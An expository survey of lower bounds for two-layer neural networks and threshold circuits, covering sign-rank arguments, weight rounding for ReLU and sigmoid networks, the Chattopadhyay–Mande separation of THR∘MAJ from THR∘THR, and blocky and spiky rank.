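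For networks, the depth of the circuit matters as much as the exponent in the sign-rank bound. An AC0 circuit of depth 6 is a six-layer threshold network, so a lower bound on its sign-rank separates two layers from six. Only the depth-3 entries separate two layers from three. The best of them requires 2^Ω(√n) hidden neurons in a two-layer network with small weights, compared with 2^(n/2)/(Bn) for inner product.

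Small circuits of depth 2 cannot have high sign-rank. An OR of M ANDs is true exactly when the sum of the ANDs minus 1/2 is positive, and each AND is a function of x times a function of y, so the sign-rank is at most M + 1. The same bound holds for an AND of M ORs, because it is the negation of an OR of M ANDs. Both circuits are also two-layer networks with M hidden gates of weight at most 1 in absolute value, so neither could separate three layers from two.

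## Does the bound survive real weights and smooth activations?

The rank argument depends on how many values a hidden neuron's weighted sum can take. With real weights, the sum can take a different value for every input, so the argument does not apply directly to trained networks. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz extend it to ReLU networks by rounding the weights to a fine grid and showing that the network still computes the same function. The rounding halves the exponent in the lower bound, and it works only if the network's output is bounded away from zero.

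### Rounding a ReLU network

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network with k hidden neurons computes f on ±1 input bits with margin γ, so its real-valued output g is always at least γ away from zero. All weights and hidden biases lie between −B and B.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz choose a whole number N and round every hidden weight and bias up to a multiple of 1/N. Each of these numbers moves by less than 1/N. A neuron has 2n + 1 of them (n weights on x, n weights on y and the bias), so its weighted sum moves by at most (2n + 1)/N. A ReLU's output never moves further than its input does. The output neuron multiplies each neuron's error by at most B and adds up k of them, so g changes by at most

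Bk(2n + 1)/N.

Let N be 2Bk(2n + 1)/γ, rounded up. Then g changes by at most γ/2, and since it was at least γ away from zero, its sign stays the same on every input.

We still need to turn the multiples of 1/N into integers. Since max(0, Nt) = N·max(0, t), we can multiply all hidden weights and biases by N and divide the output weights by N without changing g. The hidden weights are now integers of size at most about NB. The integer bound from the 2001 theorem allows output weights of any size, so it applies here.

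For example, let n = 100, B = 10, k = 1,000 and γ = 1. Then N is 4,020,000 and the integer weights can be as large as 40.2 million. The integer bound kBn + 1, with 40.2 million in place of B, limits the sign-rank to about 4 × 10^12. The table of inner product mod 2 has sign-rank at least 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, so no network of this kind with 1,000 hidden neurons can compute it. If the original weights had been integers, the limit would have been 1,000,001.

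### The cost of rounding

The grid has to become finer as the network grows, because more neurons contribute errors. The number of neurons therefore enters the bound twice, once through k and once through N. If f has sign-rank R, then roughly

R ≤ k · NB · n ≈ 4B²k²n²/γ, and hence k ≥ √(γR)/(2Bn).

For integer weights, k had to be at least about R/(Bn). Rounding replaces R with its square root. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz apply the method to Razborov and Sherstov's AND of ORs of ANDs, whose sign-rank is at least 2^(c·n^(1/3)) for some constant c. The result is

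k ≥ 2^(c·n^(1/3)/2) · √γ/(2Bn),

which still grows exponentially in n^(1/3) when B and γ are fixed. Their own constant is slightly worse, since they limit the sign-rank to 24B²k²n²/γ. The last line of their printed proof leaves out the 1/γ, which makes no difference as long as γ is constant.

For inner product with n = 100 and B = 10, the number of hidden neurons depends on the margin as follows:

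| Margin γ | Hidden neurons, at least about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,800 |
| 0.01 | 1,680 |
| 0.0001 | 168 |
| 10^−6 | 17 |
| 10^−8 | 2 |

Dividing the margin by 100 divides the bound by 10. With integer weights, the same n and B gave a bound of 1.12 trillion neurons without assuming a margin. For large n, however, the bound remains useful even when the margin is very small. If the margin γ is 2^(−n/4), computing inner product still requires on the order of 2^(n/8)/(Bn) neurons.

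We can improve these numbers by rounding only the weights on x, since the integer bound doesn't require the weights on y or the biases to be integers, and by rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/N instead of rounding up. The error then falls to Bkn/(2N), and it only has to stay below γ. The bound becomes about √(2γR)/(Bn), which is 47,000 neurons for γ = 1.

The second change avoids the square root. It appears because k output weights of size B can add up to Bk, which grows with the network. Suppose instead that the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most a fixed number A. The error is then at most An/(2N), so N no longer depends on k, and

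k ≥ 2γR/(ABn²), approximately.

With A = 10, γ = 1 and the other numbers as before, this is about 2.25 billion neurons.

### Why the margin needs a limit on the output weights

A margin condition restricts a network only if the output weights are also limited, because multiplying them by a large enough number raises any positive margin to 1. Similarly, a limit on the weights restricts a ReLU network only if there is also a margin condition, because dividing all its weights and biases by suitable constants brings them below any limit without changing the signs of its outputs.

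B and γ restrict the network only in combination. Doubling every hidden weight, bias and output weight doubles the hidden values and multiplies g by 4. B doubles and γ quadruples, so √γ/B, the quantity in the lower bound, stays the same.

Small margins arise naturally when ReLU neurons imitate threshold gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses the expression

max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z),

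which is 0 when the integer z is negative and 1 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace any threshold gate with integer weights. To test whether x is greater than y, read both as numbers and set z = x − y − 1. Doubling the expression and subtracting 1 gives an output of ±1, so the margin is 1. But the hidden weights run up to 2^(n−1). Dividing them by 2^(n−1) requires output weights of 2^n to compensate, and dividing those by 2^n as well leaves a margin of 2^(−n).

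The same replacement turns every THR∘THR circuit into a two-layer ReLU network with twice as many hidden neurons. A strong lower bound for ReLU networks with no condition on weights or margin would therefore also hold for THR∘THR, so the condition in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem would be hard to remove.

Deeper networks can easily meet the condition. The three-layer ReLU network for inner product outputs exactly 0 or 1, so subtracting 1/2 gives it a margin of 1/2. Its weights, apart from the biases, are at most 2 in absolute value.

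### Jumps and smooth curves

The rounding proof does not work for threshold gates. When a gate's weighted sum is just above its threshold, a tiny change in the weights can move it below, which drops the gate's output from 1 to 0. A finer grid makes such inputs rarer but does not shrink the jump. For example, when the greater-than gate's weights are scaled down to at most 1/2, its sums for x = y and x = y + 1 differ by only 2^(−n), so a grid much coarser than that removes the lowest bits of x and y from the comparison. A margin at the network's output does not help, because that margin can be 1 even when a hidden gate's sum is extremely close to its threshold.

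The proof works for any activation with bounded slope. The final rescaling used a special property of the ReLU, but the integer bound allows any activation, so we can replace φ(t) with φ(t/N). A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the same change in the weighted sum produces at most a quarter of the error possible with a ReLU. N can then be a quarter as large, which doubles the lower bound to about √(γR)/(Bn).

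The softplus, ln(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope stays below 1. In *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied two-layer networks of softplus units, which arise from a probabilistic model with one layer of hidden variables. Their lower bound also requires a condition on the weights, but it allows the weights to grow exponentially.

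### Sigmoid networks with a clear output

A sigmoid network usually also has a sigmoid at the output, so its output is a number between 0 and 1. The network computes f with separation ε if, for some cutoff θ, the output is at most θ whenever f is −1 and greater than θ + ε whenever f is +1. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag, in *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, require a separation of at least 1/poly(n), because otherwise an infinitesimal change in one gate could reverse the answer.

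*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* distinguishes three regimes. For two layers, sign-rank gives very different results in each:

| Regime | Size of the weights | Separation | Lower bounds from sign-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | at most polynomial | at least 1/polynomial | exponential, by rounding |
| Small-weight | at most polynomial | any positive gap | exponential if the hidden weights are integers |
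| Unrestricted | any | any positive gap | none |

In the robust regime, the rounding proof applies directly. Two sigmoid outputs that differ by ε come from weighted sums that differ by at least 4ε, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. A cutoff midway between these sums leaves a margin of at least 2ε on each side before the output sigmoid. For inner product with n = 100, B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the network needs at least about 4,700 hidden neurons.

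Maass and colleagues had already shown that robust sigmoid networks of any fixed depth compute the same functions as majority circuits of that depth, up to a polynomial increase in size. They approximate each sigmoid with a staircase of ℓ steps. Each step is a threshold gate with the same weights as the sigmoid, a different threshold and an output weight of 1/ℓ. Rounding the weights has little effect on the staircase, even though the gates jump. Each step is 1/ℓ high and, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, at least 4/ℓ wide. If rounding shifts the weighted sum by less than 4/ℓ, the sum crosses at most one edge and the staircase's output changes by at most 1/ℓ.

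For the other direction, they apply a small shift that keeps a threshold gate's sum away from the threshold, then multiply the gate's weights by a large factor. A sigmoid with these weights outputs almost exactly 0 or 1.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* derives explicit circuit sizes from this argument. A robust two-layer network with s gates, weights up to W and separation ε becomes a threshold circuit of size (Ws)²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In the other direction, replacing threshold gates with sigmoids does not increase the number of gates.

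Sigmoid networks can still use fewer gates than threshold networks within these polynomial limits. Maass and colleagues consider the function that is 1 when exactly one of x and y has a majority of ones. Five sigmoid gates in two layers can compute it, but no fixed number of threshold gates in two layers can do so for all n, whatever their weights.

The sigmoid network uses two numbers u and v, where u is positive if x has a majority of ones and negative otherwise, and v does the same for y. These have opposite signs exactly when |u − v| is greater than |u + v|. To compare the two, the network uses the function

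σ(s + t) + σ(s − t),

where σ is the sigmoid and s is a point at which it curves upwards. This function has the same value at t and −t, and for small t it grows with |t|. Evaluating it at u − v and u + v takes four hidden sigmoids, and the output gate compares the results.

Sign-rank cannot detect this saving. In ±1 form the function is a product a(x)·b(y), like parity, so its sign-rank is 1. For any other split of the input bits, its sign-rank is at most 4, because the product uv has the same signs as the function (up to an overall minus) and each factor is a number for the row plus a number for the column, which has rank at most 2.

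### Integer weights without a separation

In the small-weight regime, the output only has to be on the correct side of the cutoff, by any margin. If the hidden weights are integers between −W and W, the integer bound applies without rounding and gives the same lower bounds for sigmoid neurons as for threshold gates.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* also proves that a function has a two-layer sigmoid network with integer weights between −W and W and real biases between −1 and 1 if and only if it has a THR∘MAJ circuit with bottom weights in the same range. The sizes differ by at most a factor polynomial in n and W. GPT-6 Astra proved this equivalence after the authors asked it for functions that separate small-weight sigmoid networks from MAJ∘MAJ, noticed that all its examples had small THR∘MAJ circuits, and asked whether this was always so.

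A sigmoid network can be turned into a THR∘MAJ circuit. A hidden neuron's weighted sum over all 2n bits takes at most 4nW + 1 values, so the neuron's output is a weighted sum of tests of whether that sum equals a given value r. Each test is the difference of two majority gates. The output sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold gate can replace it.

The other direction has to deal with the top gate of the THR∘MAJ circuit, whose weights may be enormous. The sigmoid network can use only output weights of 1 and −1, so the proof encodes the large weights in the biases. For a small number δ,

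σ(u + β + cδ) − σ(u + β) ≈ cδ·σ′(u + β),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. A pair of neurons with output weights 1 and −1 thus contributes a term with coefficient c, apart from the common factor δ. With δ = 10^−6, for example, bias shifts of 0.001 and 0.000001 represent coefficients of 1,000 and 1.

Shifted copies of σ′, combined with the right coefficients, can match any function on a finite set of sums, so they can reproduce each majority gate multiplied by its top weight. By the inverse function theorem, some nearby biases make the approximation exact. For n = 100 and W = 3, each gate needs at most 2,402 replacements in either direction. The common factor δ can make the output's distance from the cutoff extremely small, which is why this construction requires no separation.

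For this class of networks, smooth activations thus reduce size by at most a polynomial factor compared with THR∘MAJ, and any exponential sign-rank bound for one model also applies to the other. The reduction can be exponential compared with MAJ∘MAJ, because some functions with small THR∘MAJ circuits need exponentially large MAJ∘MAJ circuits, as Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov showed in 1992. This exponential reduction is no longer possible if the network must have a noticeable separation.

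The equivalence does not cover networks with small real weights and no separation. These networks are at least as powerful as THR∘MAJ, but their neurons' sums can take exponentially many values on each side of the input, and there is no margin to allow rounding.

### A weight bound for unrestricted sigmoid networks

The limit of 2^O(n log n) on the integer weights that a threshold gate needs extends to whole threshold circuits, because we can replace the gates one at a time with gates that output exactly the same 0 or 1. But a sigmoid gate outputs a real number, so changing its weights changes the output gate's input.

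*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* therefore treats the two-layer network as a whole. With input bits z₁, z₂, … equal to 0 or 1, a hidden neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b outputs

1/(1 + e^(−b) · (e^(−w₁))^(z₁) · (e^(−w₂))^(z₂) · …).

We take e^(−b) and the numbers e^(−wⱼ) as new variables. For each of the 2^(2n) inputs, the condition that the network's output is correct becomes a polynomial inequality once we multiply through by the denominators, which are all positive. The coefficients are −1, 0 or 1.

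A 1996 theorem by Basu, Pollack and Roy shows that a solvable system of this kind has a rational solution of limited size. The limit depends on the number of variables, the degree and the coefficients, but not on the number of inequalities. Taking logarithms of the new variables gives weights again. Any function that a two-layer sigmoid network with s gates computes therefore also has a network with the same connections and weights of absolute value at most

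2^O(sn log(sn)).

This is far too large for the rank argument. A neuron's table has only 2^n rows, so its rank is at most 2^n whatever the weights are, and a limit on the weights helps only if it is well below 2^n. For n = 100 and s = 1, the expression is about 2^664 if we set the constant in the exponent to 1. The new weights are also logarithms of rational numbers rather than integers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a margin that would let us round them.

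No rank argument can make the bound hold in this regime, because some functions with exponential sign-rank have polynomial-size THR∘THR circuits, which unrestricted sigmoid networks can simulate. The paper's best lower bound for unrestricted two-layer networks is only n/log n gates, up to a constant factor. It applies to the selection function, which takes a list y of n bits and an address x of log₂ n bits, and returns the bit of y at that address.

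The proof uses the VC dimension. For a fixed list y, the contribution of y to each gate is a constant that can be added to the gate's bias, so changing y changes only the biases. Every possible pattern of answers on the n addresses comes from some y, so the s biases alone must shatter n points. For a two-layer sigmoid network with fixed weights, this requires n ≤ 2s·log₂(12s). With a list of a million bits, the network needs at least about 27,300 gates.

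## Why does the method fail when the weights are unrestricted?

With unrestricted weights, the table of a single hidden gate can have rank close to 2^n, so adding up the ranks gives no useful bound. Adding up sign-ranks does not work either, because some functions of exponential sign-rank have small THR∘THR circuits.

### Sign-ranks do not add up

The method fails because sign-rank, unlike rank, is not subadditive. The table of a single threshold gate has sign-rank at most 2, whatever its weights. If sign-rank were subadditive, a two-layer circuit with k hidden threshold gates could only compute functions of sign-rank at most 2k + 1, and inner product would need exponentially many gates even with unrestricted weights.

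But sign-rank is not subadditive. Take any sign matrix F, let J be the all-ones matrix of the same size, and write

F = (F + 2J) + (−2J).

Every entry of F + 2J is 1 or 3, so this matrix has the same signs as J and has sign-rank 1. The matrix −2J also has sign-rank 1. Their sign-ranks add up to 2, but the sign-rank of their sum, F, can be arbitrarily large.

The output gate adds real numbers, so the size of each entry matters as well as its sign. For example, two gates can compute equality if one outputs +1 when x ≥ y and −1 otherwise, and the other does the same for x ≤ y. The sum of their outputs minus 1 is 1 when x = y and −1 when x ≠ y. Each gate's table has the same signs as a rank-2 matrix, 2(x − y) + 1 for the first and 2(y − x) + 1 for the second. But if these matrices replace the tables, the sum minus 1 is 1 for every x and y, so the network always outputs "equal".

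Equality has sign-rank 3, so this sum causes no problem, but other sums do. If f and g are functions with values ±1, then f + g − 1 is positive exactly when both are +1, so the AND of two functions is the sign of such a sum. *Sign-Rank Can Increase Under Intersection* (Bun, Mande and Thaler, 2019) showed that an AND can have higher sign-rank than its parts, and in Bun and Juvekar's example the increase is exponential. The parts in that example are not threshold gates, so it does not settle whether a sum of a few threshold gates can have exponential sign-rank.

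### A list of equality tests

Arkadev Chattopadhyay and Nikhil Mande solved it in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy*. Their function divides x and y into l blocks of m = l^(1/3) + log₂ l bits each, so n = lm. Block i matches if xᵢ = yᵢ, where xᵢ is the i-th block of x rather than its i-th bit. The function outputs "yes" if the last matching block has an odd index, and "no" if it has an even index or no block matches.

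For example, with three blocks of two bits, let x = 01 10 11 and y = 01 10 00. Blocks 1 and 2 match and block 3 does not. The last match is block 2, which has an even index, so the answer is "no".

Chattopadhyay and Mande describe the function as a composition of three simpler ones. An XOR compares each bit of x with the corresponding bit of y. An OR over the XORs in each block checks whether x and y differ anywhere in that block. A version of the ODD-MAX-BIT function then finds the last block where x and y are identical and checks whether its index is odd.

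A small THR∘THR circuit computes all this. Let eᵢ be 1 if block i matches and 0 otherwise. The answer is "yes" exactly when

2e₁ − 4e₂ + 8e₃ − 16e₄ + … ± 2^l·e_l ≥ 1,

because the term for the last match outweighs all earlier terms of the opposite sign together. In the example the sum is 2 − 4 = −2. To compute eᵢ, read the two blocks as binary numbers. One threshold gate tests whether xᵢ ≥ yᵢ, another tests whether xᵢ ≥ yᵢ + 1, and eᵢ is the first output minus the second. The circuit therefore has 2l hidden gates and one output gate. For l = 64, each block has 10 bits, n is 640, and there are 128 hidden gates with weights of up to 512.

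For all sufficiently large l, the sign-rank of this function is at least

2^(l^(1/3)/81 − 3), where n = l^(4/3) + l·log₂ l.

Since l^(1/3) is roughly n^(1/4), the sign-rank is 2^Ω(n^(1/4)). The small-weight theorem then implies that any THR∘MAJ circuit for the function needs 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) gates.

The exponent is correct up to a constant factor. For every block i and every m-bit string a, an AND gate can test whether xᵢ and yᵢ both equal a. At most one of the gates for block i outputs 1, so their sum is eᵢ. This gives a THR∘MAJ circuit with l·2^m = l²·2^(l^(1/3)) hidden gates. Each AND gate's table has rank 1, so the sign-rank is at most l²·2^(l^(1/3)) + 1.

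The constant 81 makes the lower bound useful only for extremely large n. Even when the hidden weights are restricted to −1, 0 and 1, the bound exceeds one neuron only once n reaches about 3 × 10^14.

### Why equality, and why such large output weights?

Chattopadhyay and Mande chose the function by asking when the natural protocol fails. In this protocol, Alice and Bob pick a hidden unit at random and evaluate it. The protocol works only if their error in evaluating the unit is smaller than their advantage over a coin toss.

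Testing equality takes few bits only if a small error is allowed. Alice can send a random fingerprint of her block, and about log m + log(1/ε) bits limit the error to ε. If the output gate takes a plain majority of l equality tests, the advantage is around 1/l. An error of 1/l² is then small enough, so the protocol takes O(log n) bits and the sign-rank is only polynomial. But the output weights of ODD-MAX-BIT go up to 2^l, so the advantage can be as small as about 2^(−l), and the fingerprint needs about l bits.

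However, lists of equality tests can't have as high a sign-rank as inner product. The fingerprint protocol bounds the logarithm of their sign-rank by order l + log m, and the AND gates bound it by order m + log l. Since lm = n, at least one of these bounds is of order √n or less, while the logarithm for inner product is n/2.

### How the proof works

A better protocol might exist even though the natural one fails, so a lower bound on the sign-rank needs its own proof. This proof is modeled on Razborov and Sherstov's. The entry at (x, y) depends only on the string z that marks the positions where x and y differ. If we weight each entry by μ(z), where μ is a probability distribution, the spectral norm of the weighted table equals the largest correlation, under μ, between the function and the parity of any set of bits of z.

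It's therefore enough to find a distribution μ under which the function has correlation at most ε with every parity, and which is fairly smooth, meaning that it gives almost every z at least a quarter of its weight under the uniform distribution. By the weighted form of Forster's theorem, the sign-rank is then at least about 1/(4ε). It's enough for the smoothness condition to hold on strings with no matching block, because a random block matches with probability 2^(−m), so the chance of any match is at most l·2^(−m) = 2^(−l^(1/3)).

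In Razborov and Sherstov's pattern matrices, parities of many bits hardly affect the norm, so their proof only had to handle low-degree polynomials. Here, a parity of all n bits affects the norm as much as a single bit does.

Suppose no suitable μ exists for ε = 2^(−l^(1/3)/81). By linear programming duality, some weighted sum p of parities then has a margin of at least ε for the function, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most 1. This margin combines the worst case over all inputs with an average over the typical ones. Chattopadhyay and Mande reduce p to a low-degree polynomial and show that its values would have to be too large.

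We first average p over all z with the same pattern of matching blocks. A matching block of z is all zeros, so it never changes a parity. In a block that does not match, every non-zero string is equally likely, so the parity of any non-empty set of its bits, written as ±1, averages −1/(2^m − 1), which is almost 0. Up to a small error, averaging therefore turns each parity into a test of whether all the blocks it involves match.

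Next, we declare each block non-matching with probability 1/2. A test that involves at least d = l^(1/3) blocks then fails automatically with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d). For some choice of blocks, these large tests contribute almost nothing, and dropping them leaves a polynomial of degree below d in the remaining eᵢ. This polynomial must still represent ODD-MAX-BIT, now on l/8 positions.

The final step starts with no matches, where the answer is "no" and the polynomial has some value a > 0 (positive values now stand for "no"). In the first 10d² positions, matches are allowed only at odd indices. A single match changes the answer to "yes", so the value must become negative. Averaging over rearrangements gives a polynomial in the number of matches, with value a at 0 and values of at most 0 at 1, 2, …, 5d². By a classical theorem, a polynomial of degree at most d cannot drop below zero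 and then stay close to it over this many points, so it falls below −2a somewhere.

We now keep those matches and move to the next 10d² positions, this time allowing matches only at even indices. The answer changes back to "no", and the value rises above 4a. There are l/(80d²) = l^(1/3)/80 such steps, so the final value exceeds 2^(l^(1/3)/80)·a in absolute value. It can't exceed 1, because the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most 1, so a is at most 2^(−l^(1/3)/80). The full proof also allows p to have slightly wrong signs in places, which changes the 80 to 81.

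### What follows for threshold circuits

The first consequence is that THR∘MAJ is strictly weaker than THR∘THR. Chattopadhyay and Mande report that nobody had previously identified a candidate function for separating the two classes. The journal version, *A short list of Equalities induces large sign-rank* (2022), gives a function that linear-size THR∘THR circuits can compute but that requires THR∘MAJ circuits of size 2^Ω(n^(1/4)).

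Large hidden weights help only when the output weights are large too. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov had shown in 1992 that with a majority gate on top, polynomial-size circuits compute the same functions whether the hidden weights are small or unrestricted. They also showed that one extra layer can always replace large weights. For circuits of polynomial size, the order is now

MAJ∘MAJ = MAJ∘THR ⊊ THR∘MAJ ⊊ THR∘THR ⊆ MAJ∘MAJ∘MAJ.

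Inner product belongs to the last class but not to THR∘MAJ. Nobody knows whether it belongs to THR∘THR.

The second consequence is that high sign-rank alone can't prove a superpolynomial lower bound on the number of gates in a THR∘THR circuit, though an argument that uses something else about the function still might. Suppose a theorem derived a lower bound from the sign-rank R alone. The list of equality tests needs only 2l + 1 gates, and its log₂ R is at least l^(1/3)/81 − 3, so the theorem could never guarantee more than about 2·(81(log₂ R + 3))³ gates. Since R is at most 2^n, this is of order n³ at best.

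A similar result holds in communication complexity when Alice and Bob can consult Merlin, who sees both inputs but may lie. To find the last match, they ask whether any block in the second half matches. If one does, Merlin points to it and they check it with a fingerprint. They then continue in whichever half contains the last match. This binary search takes polylog(n) bits, while an unbounded-error protocol needs Ω(n^(1/4)). Göös, Pitassi and Watson had asked whether protocols of this kind can compute functions of large sign-rank.

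### How large do the weights need to be?

Even when the weights are unrestricted, any threshold gate on M bits with values ±1 can be written with integer weights of size at most 2^O(M log M). The weights and threshold must satisfy one linear inequality for each input. If these inequalities have a solution, they have one in which M + 1 of them hold with equality and determine the weights and threshold. Cramer's rule then expresses each weight as a ratio of two determinants with entries ±1, with the same denominator for all of them. Multiplying by that denominator gives integer weights, and by Hadamard's inequality each is at most (M + 1)^((M + 1)/2) in absolute value, or about 2^336 for M = 100.

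Gates that need weights of 2^Ω(M) are fairly easy to find. Johan Håstad closed the remaining gap in 1994 with a gate that needs weights of 2^Ω(M log M).

### Lower bounds without a weight limit

The known lower bounds for THR∘THR use other methods and are all polynomial. Kane and Williams (*Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, 2015) proved that Andreev's function needs on the order of n^(3/2)/log³ n gates and n^(5/2)/log^(7/2) n wires, even if the circuit only has to be correct on, say, 51% of inputs. Three layers of majority gates compute the function with O(n) gates, so this is a modest depth separation with no condition on the weights.

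The input to Andreev's function is a list of n bits followed by n more bits split into log₂ n groups. The parities of the groups form an address, and the output is the bit of the list at that address. If we fix the list and then all but one randomly chosen bit in each group, we get a function of the remaining log₂ n bits. Depending on the list, this can be any function of those bits, including a very hard one.

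Setting most of the input bits at random fixes the output of most threshold gates. If a majority gate reads 10,001 bits and all but one are set at random, the last bit affects the output only if the other 10,000 are tied, which happens about 0.8% of the time. In general, a gate's output remains unfixed with probability at most about log n/√n, whatever its weights, so only about s·log n/√n of s gates are left. By a counting argument, some function of log₂ n bits needs about n/log² n gates, so s must be at least of order n^(3/2)/log³ n.

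Two 2016 papers, one by Tamaki and one by Alman, Chan and Williams, raised the exponent to 2 − ε for every ε > 0, though for a much less explicit function. That function is in E^NP, the class of functions computable in time 2^O(n) with an NP oracle. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the exponent to 2.5 − ε for a function in the same class.

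Both of these steps rely on a principle due to Ryan Williams. If an algorithm can estimate what fraction of inputs a circuit accepts even slightly faster than by trying all 2^n inputs, then some function in E^NP has no circuit of that kind. The earlier algorithms replaced the output gate with a random polynomial. For a circuit with s hidden gates, the polynomial has degree about √s. The algorithm beats brute force only while this degree is below n, so s must be below n².

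Chen and colleagues handle circuits with more than n² gates by fixing most of the input bits. In most cases, this leaves fewer than n² of the n^(2.5 − ε) gates undecided. Each way of fixing the bits leaves a different circuit, and there are far too many to treat one at a time, but a relatively short list of polynomials covers nearly all of them. The algorithm processes the list in advance and looks up the right entry for each case.

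*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites no stronger bound for two layers. According to *Every Layer Counts* (2026), proving an exponential separation between two-layer and three-layer threshold circuits with arbitrary weights is still an open problem. Nobody has even ruled out that small two-layer threshold circuits (THR∘THR) can solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. The known bound for a threshold gate on top of ReLU neurons is weaker still, at n^(1 − δ) for Andreev's function.

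### Blocky rank

A replacement for rank should be subadditive and small for every threshold gate, even one with huge weights. Blocky rank has both properties. A blocky matrix has entries 0 and 1, and its ones form rectangular blocks that share no rows or columns. The identity matrix is blocky, and so is any matrix made from it by repeating or reordering rows and columns, or by adding rows or columns of zeros. *Block structure in boolean matrices of bounded factorization norm* (2025) characterizes blocky matrices as the 0/1 matrices in which no two rows and two columns meet in three ones and a zero.

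The blocky rank of a matrix is the smallest number of blocky matrices from which we can build it as a weighted sum. Take greater-than on two bits. Its table is not blocky, but the ones split into two groups, marked A and B:

| | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 01 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 10 | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| x = 11 | A | A | B | 0 |

In group A, x is greater because its first bit is greater. In group B, the first bits are equal and x has the greater second bit. Each group is a blocky matrix, so the blocky rank is 2, while the ordinary rank is 3. On n bits, there is one group for each position where x and y can first differ, so n blocky matrices are enough for a table of rank 2^n − 1.

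If we sort the rows and columns of a threshold gate's matrix by their contributions to the weighted sum, the ones form a staircase, as they do in the greater-than matrix. Avraham and Yehudayoff showed that at most n + 1 blocky matrices cover this staircase without overlap, so the bound does not depend on the size of the weights.

The table of each equality test eᵢ is an identity matrix with repeated rows and columns, so it is blocky. The weighted sum in the output gate therefore has blocky rank at most l + 1, including the constant, although its sign-rank is exponential in l^(1/3).

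### Spiky rank

*Spiky Rank and Its Applications to Rigidity and Circuits* (Hambardzumyan, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to neurons with real outputs. In a spiky matrix, each block may be any matrix of rank 1 instead of all ones. The spiky rank of a matrix is the smallest number of spiky matrices that add up to it. A diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2 and 4 has spiky rank 1. Its blocky rank is 3, because two blocky matrices with coefficients α and β can only produce the non-zero diagonal entries α, β and α + β, and none of 1, 2 and 4 is the sum of the other two.

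A ReLU neuron's table is 0 wherever its weighted sum is negative and equals the sum elsewhere. At most n + 1 blocky matrices cover the positive entries. On each block the table equals the weighted sum, which is a function of x plus a function of y plus a constant, so the block has rank at most 3. The blocks in one blocky matrix share no rows or columns, so three spiky matrices can handle them all at once. The neuron's table therefore has spiky rank at most 3(n + 1). If a weighted sum of ReLU neurons outputs exactly the entries of a matrix M, then

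number of neurons ≥ (spiky rank of M)/(3(n + 1)).

There is no condition on weights or margin. (Adding the constant to the function of x lowers the rank of each block to 2, so the 3 could be a 2.)

What's missing is a matrix with provably high spiky rank. Up to constant factors, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give these bounds, where N = 2^n and log N = n:

| Table | Spiky rank, at least | Spiky rank, at most |
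|---|---|---|
| Do x and y differ in exactly one position? | √n | n |
| Inner product mod 2 | n/log n | 2^((1 − δ)n) for some δ > 0 |
| Disjointness (no position where both are 1) | n/log n | 5^(n/5), about 1.38^n |
| Random 0/1 table | 2^n/n | 2^n/n |

The best lower bound on the spiky rank of an explicit matrix is of order log N, for the adjacency matrices of certain expander graphs, which are sparse but very well connected. This bound is of order n, and dividing n by 3(n + 1) leaves less than one neuron. A new circuit bound would require a spiky rank above order (log N)^(5/2), because the division removes a factor of n and Kane and Williams already proved a lower bound of n^(3/2) gates. The general technique in the paper can't prove a bound above order log N.

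The inequality also does not cover classifiers, because it requires the network's real output to equal the entries of M, whereas a classifier's output only has to have the right sign. A bound for classifiers would need the sign spiky rank, the smallest spiky rank of any real matrix with the same signs as M, which can be much smaller than the spiky rank of M itself. The first table in the list has constant sign-rank, and hence constant sign spiky rank, although its spiky rank grows at least like √n. Random tables have sign spiky rank of order 2^n/n, so strong bounds are possible in principle, but for inner product the known bound is only n/log n.

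### The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture

An upper bound on the spiky rank of the disjointness table would also be a notable result, for a different reason that involves the Orthogonal Vectors problem. In this problem, we are given two lists of L vectors with entries 0 and 1, and must decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about L² steps. The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in L^(2 − ε) steps when the vectors have c·log L entries.

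The answers for all pairs form part of a disjointness table. If that table were a sum of few spiky matrices, we could count the orthogonal pairs without checking each pair. Within a block, each entry is a number for the row times a number for the column, so the entries sum to the total of the row numbers times the total of the column numbers. Summing each spiky matrix this way takes only about L steps. Ryan Williams showed that a blocky rank of 2^o(n) for disjointness would refute the conjecture, and a spiky rank of 2^o(n) would do the same.

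Until recently, the main evidence for the conjecture was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than exhaustive search when clauses can be long. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains that their algorithms do not give a fast method for orthogonal vectors, and the conjecture remains open. For vectors with c·log L entries, the best known algorithm takes L^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps.

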